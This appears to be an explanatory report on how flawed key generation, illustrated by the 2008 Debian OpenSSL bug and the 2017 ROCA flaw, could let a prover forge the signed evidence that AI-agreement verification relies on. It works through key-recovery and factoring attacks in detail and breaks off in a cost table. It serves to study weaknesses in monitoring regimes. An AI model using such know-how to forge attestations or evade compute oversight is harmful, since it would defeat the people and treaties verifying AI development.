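# Shared flaws in cryptographic key generation and what they mean for verifying AI agreements

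## How AI verification depends on secret keys and random numbers

In arms control, and more recently in AI governance, verification means checking that parties keep to an agreement. An AI agreement might cap the computing power used to train a model, or require safety tests before a developer releases one. Researchers call the party being checked the prover and the party checking it the verifier. Either can be a government, and the prover can also be a company. No inspector can watch every chip in a large data centre, so many proposals have the equipment produce the evidence. For example, a chip issues a record of the software on it, a log lists the computations, or a power meter transmits its readings. Verifiers usually trust such evidence because it has a digital signature, and every digital signature depends on a secret number that code had to generate.

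Manufacturers rarely write their own key-generation code. They take it from a shared library or buy a chip that already contains it, so devices from different brands may have generated their keys in the same way. Suppose a verifier holds signed evidence from a chip, a log and a sensor, all indicating that the prover complied. If the same flawed code generated the keys for all three, their agreement may be weak evidence of compliance.

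### Keys, signatures and entropy

A private key and a public key are a matched pair of numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The owner computes a digital signature from a message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. A successful check shows only that the signer had the private key. A verifier can infer that the signer was a particular chip in a particular rack only as long as nobody else can know the key.

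Key generation is the step in which a device or program creates the key pair. It starts with a random number generator, which supplies unpredictable numbers. Hardware generators sample physical noise, such as the jitter of a fast circuit. Software generators stretch a short unpredictable seed into as many numbers as a program asks for, but the output is never harder to guess than the seed. Cryptographers measure unpredictability as entropy. A guesser faces about 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities for a value with n bits of entropy. Entropy is a property of the process that produces a number, so it is hard to judge from the number alone. Most products handle key generation, including the random numbers, with a cryptographic library such as OpenSSL, which provides ready-made code for keys, signatures and random numbers.

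RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, shows why the process matters so much. The device picks two prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get N = p × q. Take p = 11 and q = 23, so N = 253. The public key consists of N and a small exponent, here 3. The private key is an exponent d such that 3 × d leaves remainder 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 220. The number 147 works, because 3 × 147 = 441 = 2 × 220 + 1. To sign the message 10, the device raises 10 to the power 147 and keeps the remainder on division by 253, which is 120. The verifier cubes the signature, gets 1,728,000, divides by 253 and finds remainder 10, which is the message. (Real schemes sign a hash, a short fingerprint of the message, with some padding around it.)

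Anyone who splits 253 into 11 × 23 can work out the private key, 147, as easily as the device did, and can then sign anything. Real keys have an N of 2,048 bits or more, which is over 600 decimal digits, and nobody has published a way to factor such a number on existing machines if the device chose its primes at random from all those of the right size. Suppose instead that a faulty generator only ever returns one of eight primes: 11, 17, 23, 29, 41, 47, 53 or 59. Eight primes make only 28 possible pairs, so the key has less than 5 bits of entropy. An attacker can multiply out all 28 pairs, find the one that gives 253, and compute the private key.

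Longer keys do not help, because even if the eight primes had 300 digits each, the attacker would still need only 28 multiplications. N would look like any other 2,048-bit key, and every signature would verify. A forged signature would match a genuine one digit for digit, since the attacker and the device do the same arithmetic on the same numbers. The 2008 Debian OpenSSL bug was a fault of this kind in a random number generator, while the 2017 ROCA flaw in Infineon chips was in the next step, where the code built its primes.

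Some signature methods need fresh randomness after key generation. DSA and its elliptic-curve version ECDSA use a new secret number, the signature nonce, for every signature. In ECDSA the signer computes s = (z + r·d)/k modulo a public number n, where z is the hash of the message, d the private key, k the nonce, and r a value computed from k and included in the signature. Because s, z and r are public, anyone who learns k for even one signature can compute the private key as d = (s·k − z)/r modulo n.

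Verifiers also need random numbers, which they send to devices as challenges. A device must include the challenge in its signed answer, so that the prover cannot replay an old answer. If the prover can predict the challenges, it can have answers signed in advance while the machine is complying with the agreement, and send them later when it is not.

Designers can use these tools to build the evidence that the proposals call for. An attestation is a chip's signed statement of what it is and which software it runs. Many computers have a chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) that stores keys and signs attestations. In a signed log, each entry contains a hash of the previous one and the device signs the current state, so later changes can be detected. In sensor authentication, a sensor signs its readings so that a recipient can check that they came from that sensor unaltered. Someone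 who guesses a device's private key can forge all of these kinds of evidence, though some are easier to forge than others.

### Six layers and their claimed independence

Proposals for international AI agreements mix such evidence with older methods. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of these proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found on-site inspectors in seven, tamper-proof cameras in five, and on-chip verification in four. The regime they consider technically sufficient combines inspectors with physical access, cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms, and reruns of declared work. As a last resort, the verifier can have the whole facility's power cut, which requires no cryptography.

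*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of how the methods might fit together. It is a working paper from the research organisation RAND and has not yet gone through formal peer review. Baker and colleagues drew on the literature and 18 expert interviews to work out how a verifier could oversee activity that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. They split the task into four subgoals: confirming that the prover's declared computations happened as declared, that these follow the rules, that known data centres do no large undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. They found six "layers", each a set of similar mechanisms that covers all four subgoals.

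| Layer | How it works | Role of keys and random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved system software and sign certificates of what they computed | Central: the evidence is a signature |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy a random sample of the traffic between chips | Partial: unpredictable sampling, and signatures on logs that leave safe custody |
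| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and the like; trusted chips rerun parts of the declared work | Partial: choice of parts to rerun, and signatures on readings that leave safe custody |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to the verifier | Marginal |
| Interviews of personnel | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | None |
| National intelligence | States collect their own evidence | None for the evidence itself |

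The chip layer depends on keys by design. It needs secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and a private key that the system software uses to sign messages. How much the next two layers depend on keys is partly a design choice. For instance, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could read sensor logs on site under the owner's supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does. A log that an inspector reads off a sealed device needs a signature less than one that arrives over a network.

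Randomness is harder to avoid. To check a training run, the verifier reruns randomly chosen segments and compares the results. Baker and colleagues also want the model's starting values and the order of the training data to be verifiably random. A random order prevents any attack that relies on carefully arranged data, but such an attack becomes possible again if the prover can predict the order or the segments that the verifier will pick.

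Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". They claim that any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would reinforce one another. The layers that rely on machines do seem independent of those that rely on people, since a bad random number generator has no effect on whether an engineer talks to an inspector. The case for independence is weaker among the three technical layers, which differ in where the device sits and what it measures but may contain the same parts.

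In an appendix on securing the technology stack (the application, operating system, firmware and hardware), Baker and colleagues write that many verification mechanisms face shared challenges, "which may be amenable to shared solutions". Designers could disclose their designs, verifiers could confirm that the devices match them and test them for vulnerabilities, and vendors could patch any vulnerabilities found. For network taps and sensors, the appendix recommends that all parties use the same designs, which should be as simple as possible, open to inspection and perhaps jointly developed. This is a sensible defence against hidden backdoors because every party can concentrate its scrutiny on one design, but any flaw they all miss will be in every device.

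Baker and colleagues mention key generation once in that appendix. They note that if the verifier does not trust the company that designs or manufactures the chips, it is difficult to generate the keys securely and to keep the designer from abusing its power to sign firmware updates. For the second problem they propose revoking keys, a routine function of cryptographic systems, but they offer no specific remedy for the first.

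### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards together. If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred cases, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. If a shared fault also disables all three once in a thousand cases, the joint failure rate rises to roughly one in a thousand. Improving any one safeguard then barely lowers that rate.

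*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a design that spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks over an AI chip. Each block stops its part of the chip unless it receives a fresh signed licence, and each generates its own random numbers with a tiny noise circuit. The blocks only check signatures, so the random numbers serve as challenges that stop anyone from reusing an old licence. Ansari considers redundancy the design's strength, and it does help against an attacker who has to physically disable the blocks one by one. But all the blocks would presumably use the same noise circuit, so if that circuit is predictable in one block, it is predictable in all of them. An alternative design puts the checks into a single well-protected processor next to the AI chip, and Ansari calls that processor a single point of failure.

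The fault could also be deliberate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that states may distrust even open designs because the design itself could contain a subtle weakness. It cites the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard random number generator.

### The prover as attacker

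Most security engineering assumes that the owner of a device wants it to be secure. A bank, for example, wants strong keys and will hurry to replace them if a researcher finds a flaw. In AI verification, the prover operates the data centre and holds the devices, and it gains if the verifier accepts false evidence, so it has reason to forge evidence and to keep quiet about any flaw it discovers. Baker and colleagues also consider cases in which a government gets chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users to collude against the verifier. Several of the security experts they interviewed said that this differs from the threats they usually work on.

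The standard defense against such a prover is tamper evidence. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for it rather than for absolute tamper-proofing, much as the IAEA relies on seals and inspections. Baker and colleagues likewise count a private key as secure if the prover cannot read or overwrite it without leaving traces. Tamper evidence does not help if the key is guessable, because the prover can compute the private key from the public key on another machine, without touching the chip or breaking its seal.

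A known flaw in key generation also weakens one way the verification layers are supposed to support each other. Baker and colleagues expect that an attempt to defeat the on-chip layer would take many people to find hardware vulnerabilities, tamper with chips or swap a design at the factory, and that some of them might talk. Computing keys from a known flaw could take only one competent cryptographer. The prover would still need staff to run the forbidden training, so the personnel layers keep much of their value, but very few more people would need to know about the forgery.

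Verifiers can limit the prover's access by buying their own monitoring devices from suppliers they trust, which Baker and colleagues regard as an advantage of off-chip methods. This prevents a colluding manufacturer from planting a backdoor, but it doesn't protect against an honest mistake in a library that the trusted supplier also uses.

### What exists in late 2026

Hardly any of these mechanisms are in use for AI agreements. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones treaties would need most, such as on-chip metering of computation and cryptographic proof of training, still require research and development. Attestation is a partial exception. Nvidia fuses keys into its H100 AI chips at manufacture, and the chips can produce signed attestation reports. The company sells this feature to cloud customers who want to protect their data from the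 cloud provider. Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between this feature and a system that could resist a state with physical access to the chips.

The track record of such hardware justifies some caution. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's TPM despite its high security certification. The time the module took to sign revealed enough about its signature nonces to recover the private key.

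Simpler checks are further along. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established and location verification as novel. Location verification works out where a chip is from how fast it answers challenges from servers at known places. No export-control regime uses it yet, and it works only if nobody but the chip can sign the answers. Some researchers are trying to rely less on shared trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, focuses on the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that the parties need not agree on a trusted chip inside.

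The main AI powers also have no agreement yet for such systems to verify. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would begin talks by November. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), their channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was still not operational in mid-November. The two presidents then agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. The evidence on how shared key generators fail therefore comes from ordinary computing, where Debian's version of OpenSSL generated guessable keys for servers around the world for nearly two years before anyone noticed.

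## The 2008 Debian OpenSSL bug

Debian is a free version of the Linux operating system, and Ubuntu and several other systems are based on it. Its volunteer maintainers adapt programs written elsewhere and distribute them as packages. One package contains OpenSSL, a library that many programs on a Debian machine share. In September 2006, Debian released a version of this package with a small change of its own that cut off nearly all the unpredictable input to the random number generator. From then until the fix on 13 May 2008, every key the package generated came from a list short enough for anyone to compute in full.

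### Two identical lines of code

The change was meant to stop warnings from Valgrind, a tool programmers use to find memory errors. Valgrind warns when a program relies on memory that has not been given a value. Such uninitialised memory contains whatever an earlier task left there, and reading it is usually a mistake. OpenSSL read it on purpose in a few places, because the leftover data might add a little unpredictability and its developers saw no harm in it. Running Valgrind on a program that used OpenSSL therefore produced so many warnings that real errors were hard to spot. In April 2006 Richard Kettlewell filed a bug report with Debian, *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006), asking for this to be fixed.

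Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the package, traced the warnings to two identical lines in the same file. Each line, `MD_Update(&m,buf,j)`, mixed bytes from a buffer into the generator's pool. One was in the function that outputs random numbers. Its buffer was the space the calling program had set aside for the result, so the existing contents were only leftovers. OpenSSL already had a build option, PURIFY, that removed this line for use with memory checkers. The other line was in the function that takes in randomness, and its buffer usually held that randomness.

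On 1 May 2006, Roeckx wrote to OpenSSL's developer mailing list and suggested commenting out both lines. He said he had "no idea what effect this really has" and asked for opinions. He gave line numbers but did not name the functions. Someone with an openssl.org address replied that he was in favour of removing the lines if it helped with debugging. Another person reported that the PURIFY option alone had silenced the warnings in his own tests, which suggested that the first line could stay. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) reprints the exchange.

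Debian closed the bug report on 14 May 2006, but its security advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), dates the first faulty package to 17 September. A changelog entry quoted in a reader comment under LWN's *Cryptographic weakness on Debian systems* (2008) probably explains the gap. Debian moved the modified file "to the right place", so the May change had apparently had no effect.

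The two projects disagreed about whose fault the bug was. Ben Laurie, a core OpenSSL developer, wrote a furious blog post. Edge (2008), in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*, thought the post made some good points but that Laurie was unwilling to let OpenSSL take any of the blame. According to a message on the cryptography mailing list, Debian's maintainers should have tracked down the source of the uninitialised memory instead of stopping all memory from entering the pool. Cox also faulted OpenSSL for relying on a trick that made the code hard to follow, and suspected that the OpenSSL developer who replied to Debian had not looked at the code. A reader pointed out that approving a change for debugging is not the same as approving it for release, and Cox conceded that he had not considered this reading of the exchange.

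Tim Hudson had handled vulnerability reports for RSA's security software. In *The actual change* (Hudson, 2008), he says that he read the patch when Debian announced the flaw and did not see what was wrong until he looked at the whole file. Even an experienced reviewer who knows that a two-line change is disastrous can miss the reason, so it is less surprising that people without that warning missed it too.

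### What the generator lost

OpenSSL's generator keeps a pool, a running hash of everything programs feed into it. The pool starts as all zeros. A program adds to it by calling RAND_add with some bytes and an estimate of their entropy. RAND_add hashes the bytes into the pool and adds the estimate to a running total. Normally, the first bytes come from the operating system's random device, which collects noise from hardware events.

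A program gets random numbers by calling RAND_bytes, which computes them from the pool and a few values it adds itself. One of these is the process number, which Linux assigns to each running program. When a program splits into two copies, both inherit the same pool, and their different process numbers keep them from producing the same "random" numbers.

| Input | Original OpenSSL | Debian's version |
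|---|---|---|
| Bytes passed to RAND_add, including those from the random device | Mixed in | Ignored |
| How many bytes RAND_add received | Mixed in | Mixed in |
| The caller's estimate of their entropy | Added to the total | Added to the total |
| How many bytes the program requests from RAND_bytes | Mixed in | Mixed in |
| Process number, at each RAND_bytes call | Mixed in | Mixed in |
| Old contents of the output buffer | Mixed in | Ignored |

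The change in the top row caused the damage. If a program fed in 32 unpredictable bytes, the pool now depended on the number of bytes but not on their values. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) shows that to reproduce the output, an attacker must know the order in which the program calls the two functions, the number of bytes in each call, and the process number. The calls and their sizes mostly follow from the program's code, which anyone can read for free software. Only the process number still varied from one run to the next.

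Each process number leads to one RSA key, even though the search for primes has no fixed length. The program draws random candidates until it finds a prime, so one run may need 50 draws and another 400. But an attacker who starts the same program with the same process number gets the same candidates and stops at the same primes. The Debian Wiki shows the output of a scanner that recognised an SSH server's 2,048-bit RSA key as weak and reported the number of the process that had generated it, 5252.

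Debian's repair restored the first of the two lines but not the second. In the pkg-openssl-devel mailing list thread *Valgrind patch leftovers*, a user later showed that leaving out the second line had some effect. His test program started child processes until a process ID repeated. On Debian, the two children with the same ID drew the same random bytes, but on two other Linux systems they did not. The maintainer replied that programs should reseed the generator after forking, and that a process ID can hardly be counted as entropy.

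### Twenty months without an alarm

Programs did check whether the generator was ready. The remote-login program OpenSSH, for example, stops with an error if OpenSSL reports that its generator has not been seeded (Debian's *entropy.c*). OpenSSL bases that report on a running total of estimated entropy. The faulty RAND_add discarded the bytes but still added their estimated entropy to the total, so the check passed.

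The numbers came out of a hash function, so any single sequence had the statistical properties of good random data, and Cox could not think of a randomness test on one running program that would have failed. Somebody would have noticed quickly if every run had given the same output, but the process number made the output vary between runs. Cox believes that without the process number, the bug would probably have come to light long before Debian put it in a stable release.

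The only outward sign was that unrelated machines sometimes had the same key, which few people were in a position to notice. If process numbers were spread evenly, someone would need to compare about 214 keys of the same type and size, from the same kind of machine, for a 50% chance of finding a match. An administrator with a dozen servers would probably find no duplicates, and most people have no reason to compare their keys with a stranger's.

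Ryan Finnie recalls in *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) that he noticed duplicate keys in 2007, when he was running virtual servers for a marketing company. A few months after Debian released version 4.0, its first stable release with the bug, he saw that more than half of the servers he had set up with that version had the same SSH host key, which identifies a server to people who log in. Smaller groups shared other keys. He could not reproduce the problem on test servers. Eventually he replaced the duplicate keys, but he did not report the problem.

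The advisory of May 2008 explained both observations. Finnie's setup script installed the SSH server as one of its first steps on a minimal system, so the key generator got the same process number each time and produced the same key. When he investigated, he looked around the system first or added debugging commands to the script. Each extra command used up a process number, which changed the generator's process number and therefore the key. He writes that he had not realised what the duplicates implied, and he still blames himself for not working it out.

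*How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability* (2024) recounts how another system administrator ran into the weak keys while doing work for GitHub, the code-hosting site. GitHub's team had altered its login software to look up each user's key in a database by its fingerprint, a short hash of the key. This makes sense only if no two users have the same key.

Luciano Bello, the Debian developer who discovered the bug, also seems to have noticed duplicates first. In a chat log that a reader posted under Cox's article, Bello says he found the bug by accident when he needed a large number of primes and kept getting some of them twice. Cox remarked that the obvious method, generating them all in one long-running program, would not have produced any repeats, so Bello presumably started a new process for each batch.

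### How many keys there were

Published counts of the weak keys differ by a factor of nine because they cover different cases. At the time, Linux numbered processes from 1 to 32,767 by default. A program that always makes the same calls therefore had 32,767 possible random streams on a given kind of machine, one for each process number. Cox gives this figure for SSH keys of any one type and size.

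The Debian Wiki multiplies 32,767 by three to get 98,301. The generator mixes in numbers as the processor stores them, and the processors that Debian supported used three forms: 32-bit and 64-bit with the lowest byte first, and 32-bit with the highest byte first.

Yilek and colleagues counted 294,912 possible keys for each key size. They studied web servers, whose administrators usually generate keys with OpenSSL's command-line tool. The tool looks in the user's home directory for a file of randomness called .rnd and, if the file exists, feeds it to RAND_add. The file's contents made no difference, since every 1,024-byte file led to the same key for a given process number and kind of machine. If the file doesn't exist, older and newer versions of OpenSSL behave differently. That makes three cases for each process number on each of three kinds of machine, and 32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912. (They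 counted 32,768 process numbers instead of 32,767, which adds nine keys that an ordinary system would never produce.)

An attacker who knows the type of machine and the program faces 15 bits of entropy, and one who must try all nine combinations of machine and program faces about 18. Each key size had its own list of keys, and the lists were the same length. Unusual options produced keys that were missing from these lists but no harder to generate.

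To make the list, the attacker runs the faulty code once for every process number, patched to use that number instead of the real one, and stores each private key beside its public key. Yilek and colleagues estimate that this takes hours to days. The attacker can then break a key by looking up its public key in the list. For SSH, the attacker may not need the public key, because they can try to log in with each private key on the list.

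A comment posted under Edge's article two days after the advisory shows that the security project Metasploit had already published lists of keys, with advice on which to try first. Metasploit recommended process numbers below 200 for keys generated as a machine starts up and numbers between 500 and 10,000 for keys users had generated themselves. Finnie's servers fit the first case. The process numbers for the web keys that Yilek and colleagues examined were much more spread out, with only a slight bias towards low numbers, so trying those first would have saved an attacker less time.

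### How sound keys leaked

Users needed to replace more than the keys that the faulty package had generated. Weimer advised them to treat every DSA key as compromised if they had ever signed anything with it on an affected machine, even if a sound machine had generated the key, because the signature nonces on an affected machine came from the faulty generator.

DSA uses three public numbers, p, q and g. The private key is a number x and the public key is y = gˣ mod p, where "mod p" means the remainder on division by p. To sign a message with hash h, the signer draws a nonce k and computes

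r = (gᵏ mod p) mod q

s = (h + x·r)/k mod q

The signature is the pair (r, s). Dividing by k here means multiplying by the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k mod q. As with ECDSA, anyone who learns k for one signature can compute the private key:

x = (s·k − h)/r mod q

A small example uses p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2, with the private key x = 7. The public key is 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. To sign a message with hash h = 2, the signer draws k = 3. Then r = 2³ = 8. The signer computes h + x·r = 2 + 56 = 58, which is 3 mod 11, and divides by k = 3 to get s = 1. The signature is (r, s) = (8, 1).

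An attacker who knows that k was 3 computes s·k − h = 1 × 3 − 2 = 1 and then divides 1 by 8 mod 11. Since 8 × 7 = 56 = 5 × 11 + 1, the private key is 7. The attacker can confirm this by checking that 2⁷ mod 23 equals the public key, 13.

In practice the attacker is not told k, but can check each guess against the signature. In this example, only k = 3 of the ten possible nonces gives r = 8. With real numbers there are normally far too many nonces to try. But if a program has just started on an affected machine and draws its nonce in a fixed sequence of calls, k has only 32,767 possible values for that kind of machine. The attacker tries them until one produces the r in the signature, then solves for x.

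A repeated nonce is just as bad, even if the attacker cannot guess it. Suppose the same signer uses k = 3 again for a message with hash 5. The new signature is (8, 2), and the attacker can tell from the repeated 8 that the nonce is the same. Subtracting one signing equation from the other removes x and leaves k = (2 − 5)/(1 − 2) = 3. The faulty generator made such repeats likely, because two runs of a program with the same process number would draw the same nonce.

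The attacker needs a signature made with the key, which an SSH server receives when someone logs in with a DSA key. The risk therefore depended on who controlled the server or could decrypt the connection. The Debian Wiki warns that a single connection from an affected machine "may have compromised" a strong DSA key. Strong RSA keys did not leak this way because RSA signatures in SSH do not use a nonce.

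The bug also weakened encrypted web connections in which the browser and the server each pick a temporary secret and derive the encryption keys from both. An affected server picked a guessable secret even if its permanent key was sound. This was difficult to exploit on a busy site because the popular web server Apache handles visitors with many processes, and the state of each depends on every connection it has served. Yilek and colleagues built a working attack on Ubuntu's standard version of Apache, but the attacker has to record all traffic from the moment the server starts.

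### What failed together

Programs from many separate projects depended on Debian's OpenSSL. The Debian Wiki's list includes SSH keys for servers and users, web server certificates, several mail servers, the private-network program OpenVPN, the anonymity network Tor, tools for managing large groups of machines, and DNSSEC, which signs the internet's address records. The password manager pwsafe also drew its suggested passwords from OpenSSL's generator, so users had to change those passwords everywhere they had used them. An administrator could have chosen mail, web and remote-login software from different authors and still have had the same fault in all of them.

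The bug did not affect programs that got their random numbers from other sources than OpenSSL, such as GnuPG, which signs and encrypts messages. On the day of the announcement, an LWN reader asked how anyone could be sure that the warning about bad keys came from Debian. Weimer had signed it with a GnuPG key, which the bug had not weakened. The bug did affect Debian's own servers. The project suspended key-based logins and reset all passwords, in case someone had captured the passwords by decrypting old SSH sessions. According to one developer, the lockdown also stopped Debian from publishing further updates for a while, including the one for OpenSSH.

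The bug affected systems that had never run Debian. To log in to an SSH server with a key, a user generates a key pair on their own computer and copies the public key to the server. If the user's computer ran Ubuntu, an attacker could log in to that user's account by trying the private keys on the list, even if the server ran a different operating system with a good random number generator. The server would be working correctly, since it is supposed to admit anyone who has the matching private key. Similarly, a company might generate its website's key on a Debian machine and then install it on another system. Yilek and colleagues stress that only the machine that generated the key matters, so patching or replacing the web server did not fix a weak key.

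Their survey is the best measurement of how far the bug spread among web servers. They started from 59,100 addresses that users of the University of California, San Diego had visited over encrypted connections, and began contacting them four days after the advisory. During the survey, 51,838 of these servers answered at some point, and 751, about 1.4%, presented a certificate with a weak key. On the first day, 746 servers had weak keys. Some sites used the same certificate on several servers, so the 751 servers had only 473 distinct certificates.

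This is a minimum for the sample, because sites that replaced their keys in the first four days would not have been counted. The sample also favoured sites popular with an American university, and it excluded SSH, where Debian's tools generated keys automatically during installation. Many of the 751 servers kept their weak keys for months, and *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (2024) was still about using this bug to break email authentication.

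## The 2017 ROCA flaw in Infineon chips

Infineon Technologies, a German company, is one of the three largest makers of secure chips, which go into identity cards, login tokens and TPMs. It also supplies device makers with a cryptographic library for those chips. From at least 2012 until 2017, this library generated RSA keys in a way that lets an attacker compute the private key from the public key. The fault was in how the library turned random numbers into primes. The random number generator worked properly, and a chip could produce far more keys than anyone could list.

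Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner organisations found the flaw in January 2017 and published the details that autumn. They named it ROCA, short for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack", after the mathematical method they used. Infineon kept its library's source code secret, so the researchers generated keys on Infineon cards, exported the private keys and looked for patterns in the primes (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*). The idea came from earlier work in which some of them compared more than 60 million fresh key pairs from 22 software libraries and 16 smart cards. The team could often tell which library had made a key from small biases in it (Švenda, 2025, *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited*).

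### How the chips built their primes

A 2,048-bit RSA key needs two primes of 1,024 bits each. Only about one in 710 random numbers of that size is prime, and each test takes a small chip a noticeable time. Infineon's library saved time by testing only numbers of the form

p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

Here M is a fixed, publicly computable number, the product of the first several primes. For 2,048-bit keys it is 2 × 3 × 5 × … × 701. The chip chooses k and a at random. Since 65537 is prime and is not one of the primes in M, its powers share no prime factors with M, and adding a multiple of M doesn't change that. Every candidate therefore has no prime factors up to 701. Only about one random number in twelve has this property, so the chip finds a prime after about 60 tests instead of 710.

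CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) gives performance as the reason for this construction, and Nemec and colleagues also think speed was the most likely motive. Infineon called the function "Fast Prime".

The shortcut greatly reduced the entropy of each prime. In a 512-bit key each prime has 256 bits. M takes up 219 of them, which leaves 37 bits for k, and a can take about 2⁶² values. The prime therefore has about 37 + 62 = 99 bits of entropy, while a freely chosen one would have close to 256. The same calculation for a 2,048-bit key gives about 309 bits per prime. Even 2⁹⁹ possibilities are too many to try one by one, so the attack relies on the pattern that the missing entropy leaves in the primes.

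In a small example, M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A prime above 7 can leave any of the 48 remainders modulo 210 that share no factor with 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only twelve: 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173. Choosing k = 3 and the remainder 17 gives the prime p = 3 × 210 + 17 = 647. Choosing k = 4 and the remainder 47 gives the prime q = 4 × 210 + 47 = 887. The public key then contains N = 647 × 887 = 573,889.

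Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier had already published a fast, safe version of the same shortcut for smart cards in 2006. Their method starts from a fresh random remainder and multiplies it by powers of a constant. It can reach every permitted remainder and loses only about half a bit of entropy. In *Reconstructing ROCA*, Bernstein and Lange (2017) guessed that Infineon had oversimplified this method by leaving out the random starting point. The flaw's discoverers confirmed to them that the primes were powers of one number modulo M.

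### A fingerprint in every public key

The public key shows the same pattern as the primes. If p leaves the remainder 65537ᵃ and q leaves 65537ᵇ, their product N leaves 65537ᵃ⁺ᵇ, which is also a power of 65537. In the small example, 573,889 leaves remainder 169 modulo 210, which is on the list of twelve.

The same holds modulo each prime factor of M. 65537 leaves remainder 10 modulo 11, and the powers of 10 modulo 11 are only 10 and 1. An Infineon key therefore always leaves remainder 1 or 10 when divided by 11, whereas keys from a sound generator are spread evenly over ten remainders. Modulo 37, an Infineon key leaves 1, 10 or 26, out of 36 possibilities. About one sound key in 60 passes both tests by chance. Bernstein and Lange also checked 97 and 331 and found that N modulo 2 × 11 × 37 × 97 × 331 took only six values. Sound keys can take more than 11 million values, so fewer than one in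 a million would pass by chance.

The full test checks whether N is a power of 65537 modulo M. Finding the exponent is normally very hard, but M is a product of small primes, so a computer can split the problem into many small ones, solve them and combine the answers within microseconds. Nemec and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging a sound 512-bit key at about 1 in 2¹⁵⁴, and lower still for longer keys. Their test flagged all 3 million keys from the flawed library and none of a million keys from OpenSSL.

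This makes ROCA keys much easier to recognise than Debian's. Anyone can test a single key without a list of weak keys or a second key for comparison. Owners can use the test to find out whether they need a new key, and attackers can use it to choose which keys to attack.

### From the public key to the private key

To factor N, an attacker needs a and k for one of its primes, p. The attacker guesses a, which gives the remainder of p modulo M, and then calculates k.

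Don Coppersmith published the method for the second part in 1996. He showed that someone who knows half the bits of one prime, p, can compute the rest. Knowing the remainder of p modulo a large enough number also works. Suppose that N = 573,889, as in the small example, and that k is at most 4. The attacker guesses that p leaves remainder 17 when divided by 210, so 210k + 17 must be a multiple of p for the right k. Because 210 × 112,045 leaves remainder 1 when divided by N, the attacker can multiply 210k + 17 by 112,045 and subtract multiples of N to get k + 183,098, which is also a multiple of p. N and k × (k + 183,098) are multiples of p too.

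Any sum of whole-number multiples of these three expressions is again a multiple of p. A standard algorithm called LLL searches for a sum with small coefficients. One such sum takes 5 times k × (k + 183,098), subtracts 915,399 times k + 183,098, and adds 292,056 times N. Everything large cancels:

5k² + 91k − 318

For k from 0 to 4, this expression lies between −318 and 126. Both primes are below 1,050, so neither can be smaller than 546, and the only multiple of p in that range is 0. The attacker therefore solves 5k² + 91k − 318 = 0 and gets k = 3. Then p = 3 × 210 + 17 = 647, which divides N. If the guess of 17 had been wrong, the calculation would not have produced a divisor of N, and the attacker would have tried the next remainder.

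The attacker could have tried all five possible values of k. The algebra is useful for real keys, where the unknown part can be hundreds of bits long and the method still finds it in a fraction of a second.

For a 2,048-bit key, a has about 5 × 10⁷⁶ possible values, far too many to try. Nemec and colleagues reduced the number of guesses by replacing M with one of its divisors, M′. In the small example, a number that leaves remainder 17 modulo 210 also leaves 17 modulo 30, because 30 divides 210. The powers of 65537 take only four values modulo 30 (1, 17, 19 and 23), so four guesses replace twelve. The smaller divisor makes the unknown larger. Since 647 = 21 × 30 + 17, Coppersmith's method now has to find 21 instead of 3. It can do so as long as the divisor is larger than the fourth root of N, which is about 27.5 here, so 30 is just large enough.

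Choosing the best M′ takes some searching, because each prime factor of M kept in M′ makes M′ larger but may also increase the number of guesses. For 512-bit keys, dropping the factor 167 shortens M by about 7 bits and divides the number of guesses by 83, which makes it the best factor to drop first. This search is needed only once for each key size. The attacker also needs to find only one of the two primes. Since the fingerprint reveals a + b, the attacker can search only half of the range, chosen so that it always contains the exponent of either p or q.

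For 2,048-bit keys, M has 971 bits and the fourth root of N has 512. The researchers chose an M′ of 553 bits, which left about 21 billion guesses. Each guess took 0.212 seconds on one processor core, using Coppersmith's method to find an unknown of about 471 bits.

### What it cost to break a key

| Key length (bits) | Size of M (bits) | Least size the method needs (bits) | Guesses, at most | Time on one core, at most | Rented computing, at most |
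|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 219 | 128 | 600,000 | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 | 475 | 256 | 550 million | 97 days | $76 |
| 1,952 | 475 | 488 | Method fails | – | – |
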